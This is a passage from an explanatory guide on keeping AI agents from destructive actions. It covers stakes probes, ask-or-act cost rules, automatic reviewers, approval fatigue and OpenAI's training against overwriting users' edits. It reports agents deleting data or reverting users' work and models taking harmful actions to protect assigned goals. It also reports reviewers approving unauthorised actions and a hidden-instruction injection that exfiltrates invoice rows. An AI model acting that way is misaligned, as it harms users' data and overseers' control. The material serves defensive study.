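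GPT-4o labelled the test data too, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. The researchers checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with its labels. A bigger concern for agents is that the researchers removed unclear cases from the test data as well. An agent that has just found an unexplained volume called vol-7 faces that kind of case.

The best probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a second copy of Llama-3.3-70B judging the conversation needs about 140 billion. The probes use roughly a million times less compute than the medium-sized models that matched their accuracy. These comparisons assume that Llama is already running the conversation, so obtaining its activations takes no extra compute.

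With false alarms limited to 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe catches 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor catches 55%. If ten conversations in a thousand were high-stakes, the probe would catch about four of them and raise about ten false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a monitor that needs more compute. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model worked as well as sending it all of them.

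Some of the probe's mistakes came from single words. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". Humour or respectable language, such as a call for "responsible money laundering", could lower a dangerous request's score. A request for help with harassing people also scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary. An agent's session often has a similar structure, with one consequential step among hundreds of routine ones.

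In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether activations add anything to the words by comparing a word-based monitor, a probe and a combination of the two. The data came from the earlier study and were apparently the medical notes. The last two columns show the share of high-stakes texts caught with alarm settings meant to keep false alarms below 5% and 10%.

| Monitor | AUROC | Caught, 5% setting | Caught, 10% setting |
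|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.940 | 38% | 67% |
| Activations only | 0.945 | 50% | 65% |
| Both | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |

The three have almost the same AUROC, but the combination catches far more at the strict setting. McKenzie and colleagues found their own word-based classifier much worse than the probe. They trained it on messages invented by GPT-4o and tested it on real ones, which use different vocabulary. This may explain why the results disagree. The disagreement also suggests that a word-based monitor can work well on one familiar kind of text, such as medical notes, without being much use elsewhere.

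### Probes on agents' tool calls

A conversation can be high-stakes while every tool call in it is harmless, so an agent's developer also needs to know how risky the next call is. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes on activations from just before each call to predict whether it would be low, medium or high risk. Low-risk calls were mostly lookups, medium-risk calls created or wrote something within limits, and high-risk calls involved logging in, contacting outsiders or running dangerous commands.

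The probe was right 90.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 88.5% for Gemma 3 27B, but these figures overstate how well it detects risk. In the GPT-OSS test, 876 of the 987 calls were low risk, so always answering "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time. The probe had still learned to identify many high-risk calls, finding 49 of the 69 with 20 false alarms, but it found only 24 of the 42 medium-risk calls.

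Keywords determined the risk labels, and many of the probe's strongest signals concerned passwords and accounts. The probe may therefore detect that a session involves logging in, rather than that a mistake would have serious consequences. Like the MCP hints, the labels describe the type of action, not its target. When Tatsat and Shater applied the probes to a different set of tools, the risk predictions transferred less well than the predictions of whether the agent needed a tool at all.

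Gao instead tested whether activations could predict that an agent was about to obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The agent, a small Qwen model, attempted each case ten times. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt when its threshold was meant to allow 5% false alarms. This can happen when a few safe attempts get very high scores, because a strict threshold has to be set above them. The main probe caught two of the 38, as did a monitor that used only the visible text. With a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, the main probe caught about half but raised false alarms in 18.7% of the cases with a safe attempt.

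False alarms also add up over a long job. If each of *n* harmless steps independently has a probability *p* of raising one, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a probe wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, a harmless ten-step job has a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. At a 1% rate, a harmless job of 300 tool calls has a 95% chance. Steps in the same job resemble one another, so the real figures would probably be lower, but a probe that works well on single messages could still interrupt most long jobs.

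Probes that detect mistaken tool calls have a related weakness. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a probe trained on ordinary calls still works when someone attacks the agent.

Even a perfect probe could not reveal what vol-7 is if nothing in the session links it to a server. Gao proves that a model's activations add no information about an outcome beyond what is already in the text, since the model computes them from that text by a fixed rule. A request to reset staging looks routine, so the probe might well give it a low score, and a developer reassured by that score would repeat the agent's mistake.

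### Does the signal affect what the model does?

Changing only how bad a situation is makes a better test than comparing unrelated texts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of activation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words. Such patterns don't require the model to feel anything. In one test, a user says they took a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. Anthropic reports that as the dose rises to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" pattern becomes stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. Only the number changes, so a trigger word like "emergency" can't explain the result. The model has some internal measure of severity, at least for a danger that its training data describe well.

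To test whether a pattern affects behaviour, researchers can alter the activations while the model is running, which they call steering. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B. They averaged its activations over 50 high-stakes prompts and over 50 low-stakes ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

*v* = mean(high-stakes activations) − mean(low-stakes activations)

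They then added α*v* to the model's activations, or subtracted it, as the model wrote, with α equal to 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Adding the vector on low-stakes prompts made the answers more hesitant, with more disclaimers and words like "carefully". Subtracting it on high-stakes prompts made the answers more direct. The effects grew with α.

The published examples are less convincing than that summary. One user asked whether to go for a walk or do some stretching. With the vector added, the model gave cautious but irrelevant advice to think carefully about finances before buying a new laptop. In another example, the prompt was about leaving a stable job to become an artist, and the model recommended ending an abusive relationship even before any steering.

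The high-stakes prompts came from questions about relationships, careers, children, moving house and investments. A vector made from them could represent "major life decisions" or "money" as well as stakes, which would explain the laptop example. The researchers showed the effects through examples rather than measuring how often they occurred.

The experiment shows that changing these activations can change the model's tone, but not that the model normally relies on the same direction to decide how careful to be. Adding enough of almost any vector will change what a model writes, so a random vector of the same length would be a useful comparison. Another useful test would be to remove the direction from the model's activations on high-stakes prompts and check whether the model becomes less careful while still answering the question. For an agent, the outcome to measure is the number of harmful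 tool calls, because a model can write a cautious paragraph and still make a tool call that deletes the disk.

Anthropic has measured how internal patterns affect tool calls, though not with a vector for stakes. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that adding positive emotion patterns raised destructive tool calls by about 4%, while adding negative ones, or patterns for traits such as caution and perfectionism, lowered them by about 5–6%. Positive emotion patterns also grew stronger over the five actions before a destructive call. These results are more direct evidence that internal states affect agents' actions. But the effects are small, and adding a pattern for "cautious" could make a model slower to act in general without making it any better at telling a scratch disk from a customer database.

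### Good judgement with different policies

In emergency medicine, models can judge stakes well and still act in ways that don't match their judgement. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) revisited an earlier study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, sent only 48% of emergency cases to hospital. They asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care, then asked in a separate query what the patient should do.

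The models ranked the patients very well, with AUROCs from 0.95 to 0.99 on 576 cases. They included GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly used. The referral decisions varied much more. ChatGPT Health unnecessarily referred about 10% of non-emergency cases, while the other models shown unnecessarily referred 12% to 28% and caught 94% to 100% of emergencies.

The researchers then told the models how to weigh the two errors. When they told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. So part of the problem was how readily the model acts on a given probability by default, rather than its medical knowledge.

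Policy doesn't explain all of the results. At the same rate of unnecessary referrals, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. Some small models barely responded to the stated costs without reasoning, and the Claude models adjusted in the right direction but less than instructed. The researchers also asked for each probability directly. An agent about to delete a disk isn't normally asked how likely the disk is to be important, so it could answer that question well when asked and still never consider it on its own.

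### Higher stakes don't always improve decisions

*CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) changes the stakes of professional dilemmas while keeping the correct answer the same. It tests 12 models on honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. A panel of three language models judges whether each answer follows the relevant professional rule.

Answers were appropriate 93.7% of the time when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low. The gap stayed between 9 and 11 points whichever judge the researchers used. This could suggest that the models take more care when more is at stake, but the gap varied widely across the 144 combinations of model, profession and value. It was more than 20 points in 43 of them, and in five of those the models did worse at high stakes.

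On medical honesty, Llama 3.1 70B gave appropriate answers 100% of the time when the information it might withhold was serious but 8.8% when it was minor, although doctors have the same duty to be open in both cases. On medical confidentiality, by contrast, Gemma 3 27B's rate of appropriate answers fell from 92.5% at low stakes to 30.0% at high stakes. Ten of the 12 models did worse on medical confidentiality when the stakes were higher.

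Both results fit the simpler explanation that severity makes models more likely to disclose information. This helps when disclosure is right and hurts when it is wrong. Similarly, a software agent that learned a database was about to fail on payday might attempt a drastic repair because the stakes were high, when it should have called the engineer on duty.

### When a goal competes with a harm

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) directly tested whether a model is less likely to cause harm when the harm is more severe. They gave Qwen2.5-32B goals that it could achieve only by doing something harmful. The 14 goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing 100 deaths. The harms fell into six categories, each with three levels of severity. For sabotage, the levels were interrupting an internal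 test service for ten minutes, halting an approved software release for a day, and disabling a hospital's patient monitors for an hour.

The model ranked the harms consistently. When it compared them in pairs, a single scale of severity predicted its answer for 98% of the pairs, and the scale broadly matched the intended levels. The researchers then made it choose between the goal and avoiding the harm, in all 252 combinations. They measured its preference for causing harm, *D*, from the probabilities it gave to the two answers, and fitted

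*D* ≈ constant + *b* × goal importance − *c* × harm severity

Higher severity restrained the model, but a more important goal offset the effect. The formula explained 56% of the variation in combinations it had not been fitted to, compared with 30% for severity alone and 23% for the goal alone. The model weighed severity against the goal instead of treating severity as a limit. This isn't always a fault, because the harmful option is sometimes the right one. Most people, for example, would send a false notice of a ten-minute outage if it prevented 100 deaths.

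The way the model had to respond also made a large difference. The researchers turned 94 of the combinations into short stories and gave them to the model in several forms:

| Form of the test | Harmful choices or actions |
|---|---|
| Pick one of two answers | 37.5% |
| Describe the next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Make one tool call | 73.8% |
| Use a mailbox, with the facts and the harmful option stated | 45.3% |
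| Use a mailbox, with the facts open but the option not stated | 25.4% |
| Use a mailbox and find the facts | 2.8% |

On the same dilemmas, the model was much more likely to choose the harmful action when making a tool call than when answering in a sentence. A developer who tested the model only by asking what it would do would therefore underestimate the risk. In 84% of the runs in the last row, the model neither caused the harm nor refused, so the 2.8% harm rate there may not reflect restraint.

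These results all come from one fairly old open model. A software agent whose goal requires a harmful step should usually refer the problem to someone. The results don't show how often the model did this, because the researchers counted referrals together with safe alternatives and runs that never reached a decision.

### Three failures that look alike

If an agent deletes a production database when the session made clear that the database was important, it may have failed to notice the stakes, noticed but misjudged them, or judged them correctly and acted anyway. The deletion looks the same in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy.

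*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) tests separately whether a model knows about a risk, spots it and avoids it. The first test describes a risky action in general terms and asks the model to judge it. The second asks the model to spot the same risk in a concrete scenario, and the third puts the model in that scenario and lets it act. The paper reports gaps between knowing about a risk and spotting it, and between spotting it and avoiding it.

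A model that passes the second test and fails the third may simply not have noticed the risk in the third, because only the second test includes a question that prompts it to look for one. Determining whether the model missed the risk or noticed and ignored it requires evidence from before the action that doesn't depend on asking, such as the model's written reasoning or its activations.

| Failure | Before the call, without asking | When asked separately | What should reduce the failure |
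|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | No sign of the stakes in reasoning or activations | The model may well answer correctly | Showing the fact again just before the call |
| Misjudging | Signs of the stakes, but too weak or about the wrong loss | The model rates the harm wrongly | Explaining who would lose what |
| Acting anyway | Clear signs that the loss would be serious | The model rates the harm correctly | Stating the cost of an error, or changing the model's policy by training |

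The triage models mostly belong in the last row, because their rankings were good and stating the costs changed their decisions. The food delivery example shows what misjudgement can look like in a probe, though the probe may be wrong rather than the model.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its activations indicate it is aware the actions are transgressive while it takes them. If that reading is right, a clearer warning would not have been enough to prevent those actions. But a probe for transgression could miss high stakes, and vice versa, because an agent can exceed its authorisation harmlessly or do great damage while following orders.

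The shop could test its own agent on disposable copies of the vol-7 session that differ in one line. In half of them, the provider lists vol-7 as attached to `prod-db-1`, and in the other half to `staging-db-1`. If the agent deletes the volume equally often in both halves, the line didn't affect its decisions, and its reasoning before the call may show whether it considered the line. If it deletes the production volume less often but still sometimes, the shop could examine the runs that end in deletion.

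The shop should also include sessions in which the word "production" appears but nothing valuable is at risk, such as one with a note saying that vol-7 was a production disk until somebody moved the data last year. If an agent or a probe reacts as strongly to that note as it does when valuable data is at risk, it has learned to respond to the word "production".

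## Decide whether to act, ask or stop

An agent that has recognised what could be at stake still has to decide whether to delete vol-7, ask somebody first, or leave the volume alone. Asking about everything would waste people's time and attention, and OpenAI tests its models for needless requests for confirmation as well as for destructive actions.

### When a question is worth its cost

The choice between acting and asking depends on four quantities:

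- *p*, the probability that the action is a serious mistake
- *q*, the probability that asking catches the mistake
- *L*, the loss if the mistake goes ahead
- *c*, the cost of asking, including the person's time and any delay

An agent that acts without asking has an expected loss of *pL*. If it asks, it pays *c* for certain, and a mistake still gets through with probability *p*(1 − *q*). Asking is therefore cheaper when

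*c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the expected loss that asking prevents.

Suppose losing the production database would cost the shop $200,000, and asking someone takes $5 of their time and catches 80% of mistakes. Asking prevents an expected loss of *p* × 0.8 × $200,000, or *p* × $160,000. This exceeds $5 whenever *p* is above 1 in 32,000, so the agent should ask unless it has extremely good evidence that vol-7 is disposable.

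The value of *q* depends on whom the agent asks. A developer who has never heard of vol-7 may catch almost no mistakes, while the engineer on call for the orders database would probably recognise the volume. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent's later steps build on its earlier ones, so *L* should also include everything that follows from a wrong action.

OpenAI uses a similar formula to choose which possible bugs its code-reviewing agent should report. The formula multiplies the probability that a finding is correct by the loss it would prevent, then subtracts the effort of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm. The simple asking rule has no term for false alarms. A company could account for them by raising *c*, since unnecessary questions may make people less attentive to important ones later.

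### What a tested backup changes

If a copy of the database would survive the deletion, *L* is much smaller. Suppose restoring the database takes 40 minutes, and the lost sales and missing orders cost $2,000. The agent should then ask only if *p* is above 1 in 320.

That assumes the restore works. If it fails 1% of the time and the shop then loses the full $200,000, the expected loss from a wrong deletion is about $4,000 and the threshold is about 1 in 640. If it fails 10% of the time, the threshold drops to about 1 in 3,500. An untested backup is a poor reason for an agent not to ask first.

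### Checking before asking

The agent can often look something up instead of interrupting anyone. The same formula applies, but *c* is now the cost of the check and *q* is the share of mistakes it would reveal. Suppose there is a 1% chance that deleting vol-7 is a mistake, and that listing the attached servers costs one cent and would reveal 95% of such mistakes.

| What the agent does | Expected cost |
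|---|---|
| Deletes vol-7 immediately | $2,000 |
| Asks, then deletes if the person agrees | $405 |
| Checks, then deletes if the result looks safe | $100 |
| Checks, then asks if the result looks safe | $25 |

Using the check alone is better than acting or asking without it. Checking and then asking is better still, provided the person doesn't overlook the same mistakes as the check. A reassuring result lowers *p* from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000, which is still far above 1 in 32,000. If the check missed only one mistake in a thousand, *p* would fall to about 1 in 100,000 and the agent could skip the question.

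A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does next. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a delivery address that an agent stored 60 days ago. The agent can use it unchecked to send printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. They prove that as the potential harm from an error rises, the best choice can change from acting without a check, to checking first, to declining without a check. An imperfect check leaves some risk even when its result is reassuring, and at high enough stakes that risk is too great for the agent to act, whatever the check shows.

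An agent can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop rather than ask. Suppose postponing the reset would cost $500 in testers' time. At *p* = 1%, asking has an expected cost of $405, so it is the better choice. At 2%, the expected cost of asking rises to $805 because the person might wrongly approve the deletion, so the agent should postpone the job until it has better evidence. *CATWAY* (2026) gives robots a similar choice between carrying out an instruction, asking about it and refusing. Under the paper's penalties, a robot whose only doubt is whether an instruction is unsafe should carry it out only if the probability that the instruction is unsafe is below 1 in 19.

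Models don't necessarily follow such rules even when they are given the penalty for each choice. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) tested six open models on working out why a simulated robot had failed at a task. Each model could act on its own diagnosis or ask a simulated person who named the true cause 80% of the time. When a question carried three times the penalty of a retry, the model should have asked whenever its diagnosis had less than a 59% chance of being right. At ten times the penalty, it should never have asked. No model adjusted to the penalties in this way, and some asked every time.

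In another version, the models could read the robot's force sensor for a small penalty instead of asking a question. When questions carried a large penalty, reading the sensor was the best choice for four of the six models. The models were small, with at most 16 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may well choose better.

### Where the rule goes wrong

An agent is unlikely to be able to estimate *p* precisely enough to apply the threshold for vol-7. Even 96,000 similar deletions without a mistake would only just show, with 95% confidence, that the mistake rate is below 1 in 32,000. An agent may estimate *p* at one in a million because everything it has read suggests that vol-7 belongs to staging. But if one such judgement in a thousand rests on a false assumption, such as that the agent is connected to the right account, *p* could be hundreds of times higher.

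Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models in their medical study ranked patients well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases it rates at 20% turn out to be emergencies. The researchers suggest having experts review a sample of cases and choosing the cut-off that works best on them. A company could do this with its agent's past deletions, though a few hundred cases would be too few to measure risks as small as 1 in 32,000.

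Mentioning the stakes can also distort an agent's probability estimates. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, asked four AI code reviewers for the probability that a code change would fail its tests, and for a decision on whether to accept it. They then told the reviewers that accepting a faulty change was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one. This should have affected only the decision, yet the stated probabilities moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Much of that was ordinary variation between runs, but for three of the four reviewers the movement was 4 to 7 points larger than when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

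When the prompt included the higher penalty, all four reviewers did worse than if they had rejected every change. Losses fell when ordinary software applied the same penalties to the probabilities the reviewers had given under equal penalties, but the software rejected nearly every change. It is still safer to ask for *p* first, without mentioning the penalties, and do the multiplication in code.

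*L* can be even harder to estimate than *p*. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 wrong deletions cost $1,000 each and the other costs $200 million. The average is about $201,000, but there is a 90% chance that a company's first 100 wrong deletions all cost $1,000. A company that estimated *L* from those 100 would set it at $1,000 and tell its agent to ask only when *p* is above 1 in 160.

The average loss is also the same for a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $200 million as for a certain loss of $200,000, although only the larger loss might bankrupt the company. Wang and colleagues therefore let their agent act only if both the expected loss and the probability of a loss above a chosen size are low enough.

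Some harms can't sensibly be given a monetary value. If an agent deletes a hospital's allergy records, a patient may die, and saving the staff a few minutes doesn't compensate that patient. The company can still estimate *p*, but it has to decide what risk it may impose on people who haven't agreed to it.

Many small actions can also add up to a large loss. Suppose an agent is deleting 1,000 old files, each with a 1% chance of being one that somebody would pay $20 to keep. Asking about one file prevents an expected loss of 16 cents, so a $5 question about a single file is not worthwhile. But the expected loss from all the deletions is $200, and one question about the whole list could prevent $160 of it if the person reads the list carefully.

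A series of steps can also cause harm even when each step would be harmless alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then asking to send that file. The recipient and the tool are both permitted and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer can't see the problem without knowing where the file's contents came from.

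### Expected loss and fixed prohibitions

A fixed prohibition rules out an action however small its expected loss seems. The main argument for fixed prohibitions is that they don't require anyone to estimate *p* correctly. An agent that is wrongly certain that vol-7 belongs to staging will calculate a tiny expected loss and try to delete the volume, but software that refuses to delete attached volumes will still stop it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail, and that the damage an agent could do grows with its access. Anthropic therefore puts most of its engineering effort into hard limits on what an agent can reach.

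Weighing risks can also lead a reviewer to approve an action it has recognised as unauthorised. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports this in the automatic reviewer of OpenAI's Codex, which rates how clearly the user authorised an action and, separately, how risky the action is. In one test, the reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations for 15 of those approvals described the effect as small, limited or reversible. A fixed rule against acting on a low authorisation rating would have blocked all 16.

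The main argument against relying on prohibitions is that they leave gaps, as the rule about Git commands did at PocketOS. A broader rule blocks legitimate work, because an agent forbidden to delete production volumes can't do routine storage maintenance. Refusing to act can also do damage, for example if a server is about to run out of space.

Expected loss can help a company decide which actions to prohibit. Suppose a ban on deleting production volumes means an engineer has to do ten deletions a month by hand, at $20 each. The ban costs $200 a month, so it pays for itself if it prevents one $200,000 accident every 83 years. Prohibitions make most sense for actions that software can recognise and the agent rarely needs. The agent can use the asking rule for other actions.

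### Why 93% approval is not a 93% miss rate

The 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts doesn't show how many of the approved actions were mistakes. Suppose two people each review 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous:

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Other requests rejected | 61 of 990 | 69 of 990 |
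| Requests approved | 93% | 93% |
| Dangerous requests missed | 10% | 90% |

A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of these requests. To estimate *q*, researchers have to know which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic tested how often people reject dangerous commands in an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each tester's session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support making automatic review the default in its own product.

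If *q* is 0.136 rather than 0.8, the agent should still ask about vol-7 whenever *p* is above about 1 in 5,400. But asking helps much less, lowering the expected cost only from $2,000 to about $1,730 when the chance of a mistake is 1%.

Studies of other reviewers also suggest that attention falls. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. They approved less code written by people over the same period, so they weren't becoming more lenient with all code. However, the agents may have improved, which would mean some of the extra approvals were deserved.

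Doctors have had this problem with automatic warnings about drugs. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of warnings about drug interactions. At one hospital, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review found that 92% of the alerts were clinically insignificant. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes: people may have too much information to process, or they may stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. Anthropic's experiment can't separate the two, because testers who had seen more prompts had also been working for longer.

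People who tire of prompts may also switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a good decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust. Designers should therefore be wary of treating a user's past approvals as permission for similar actions. They should also count how often a safeguard would prompt the user, as Waghmare and Sufi did by replaying recorded runs.

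### What a useful question contains

People make better decisions when a prompt explains the consequence. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
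| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from providing more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The volunteers also saw far more unsafe requests than most users would, which probably kept them alert.

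The best prompt raised *q* in the asking rule from 45% to 76% and added 17 seconds to the decision. That delay is well worth it when a production database is at risk, but not for a scratch file.

### Automatic reviewers

Several companies now have a separate AI model approve or block an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Reading files and editing them within the project need no review. For most other actions, a fast classifier checks the action first, and a slower one reasons about anything the first flags. Both classifiers see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't persuade them to approve an action. When they block an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

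*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in Codex. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer should refuse, among other things, destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. In a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and blocked seven, and Codex had to stop and ask the user in only three cases.

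The published error rates vary enormously from test to test:

| Reviewer and test | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Safe or authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real actions inside Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's planted commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Codex, tests by Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% of invented cases | 0.9% of real requests |
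| Claude Code, ambiguous tasks from Yang and colleagues | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Codex, the same kind of tasks | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |

The planted commands were obviously dangerous, whereas Yang and colleagues used a benchmark that deliberately leaves the limits of each task unclear. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without mentioning that some belong to a colleague. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in their tests, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the reviewers were unlikely to catch them.

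When the researchers added the missing limits to the requests, Claude Code's reviewer missed 8% of the unauthorised actions and Codex's missed 20% to 26%. Both reviewers also blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. Stating what an agent may delete can therefore help more than improving the reviewer.

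Anthropic found that when its classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

A reviewer that reads only the command can also miss what the command does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer that first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access. It then checks what changed and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. They tested it on project tools that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. In Claude Code, replacing the built-in reviewer with theirs cut the share of tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

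Observing the effects mainly reduced false alarms. The same model blocked 1.0% of harmless versions of the tools when it was shown a command's real effects, and 61.8% when it had to predict them. The trial run added about half a second to each approved command. It wouldn't work for vol-7, because the cloud provider carries out the deletion and restoring a local copy of the project wouldn't bring the volume back.

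The agent still needs to ask about vol-7 even if a reviewer catches 83% of mistakes, because if *p* is 1% before the review, it is still about 1 in 600 afterwards. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Its own testers caught few dangerous commands, but a rare question about a named database is different from the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts, which suggests that they read some requests much more carefully than others.

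### The decision about vol-7

The agent should start with a quick check of whether vol-7 is attached to a production server. If it is, the agent should stop and tell the developer.

If only staging uses the volume, the agent can set it aside for a week instead of deleting it. Fixing a mistake would then cost perhaps $50 of somebody's time, so the agent needs to ask only if *p* is above 1 in 8.

If no server has vol-7 attached and the records don't explain what it is for, the agent should ask the engineer who looks after the shop's storage. A useful message might be:

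> I'm resetting the staging database and can't tell what vol-7 is for. It isn't attached to any server, but something wrote to it ten minutes ago. If I delete it, we can't restore it. I can leave it alone and give staging a new volume, which would cost a few dollars in extra storage. Does anyone need vol-7?

If nobody replies, the agent should keep the volume and finish the reset with a new one.

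## Train agents to avoid destruction and test the result

Companies can also train the model itself to leave other people's work alone. OpenAI does this for its coding agents and publishes scores for new models. But a good score means little if the model got it by not completing the tasks, or if the tasks were unlike those in which agents have caused damage.

### Rewarding a model for leaving the user's edits alone

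OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes the user had made during the same session. Suppose a programmer corrects a price in a file while the agent is rewriting another part of it. If the agent notices the unfamiliar change and runs `git reset --hard` to return the project to its last committed version, it will erase the programmer's correction.

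OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company trained against this using reinforcement learning, with a second model playing the user. The simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI also instructed Codex to sort out conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

A reward like this is easy to compute because the training program has a record of the simulated user's edits, and nobody has to assign a value to each one. But without those values, the reward doesn't train the model to distinguish valuable files from worthless ones.

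OpenAI then tested how well its models preserve a user's changes, with 1 as a perfect score. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger thezvi notes that the original GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66 and that 0.88 still means failure in 12% of cases. The rise from 0.76 to 0.88 can't be credited to the new reward alone, because the new instructions and a more capable model arrived at the same time.

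### What the overwriting score leaves out

In a harder test, the agent has to undo its own changes at the end of a long session and leave the user's changes intact. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 on this kind of task.

| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Preserves the user's work in long cleanups | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
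| Reverts its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scores best in the top row and worst in the other two. A developer who saw only the top row would choose the wrong model for a cleanup job. It is simpler for an agent to leave an unfamiliar edit alone than to work out, hours later, which of several hundred changes it made itself.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped relying on extra-cautious instructions and tried to train the same restraint into the model while making it more autonomous. It also published a combined score, which counts a task only if the agent finished it correctly and overwrote nothing it should have kept:

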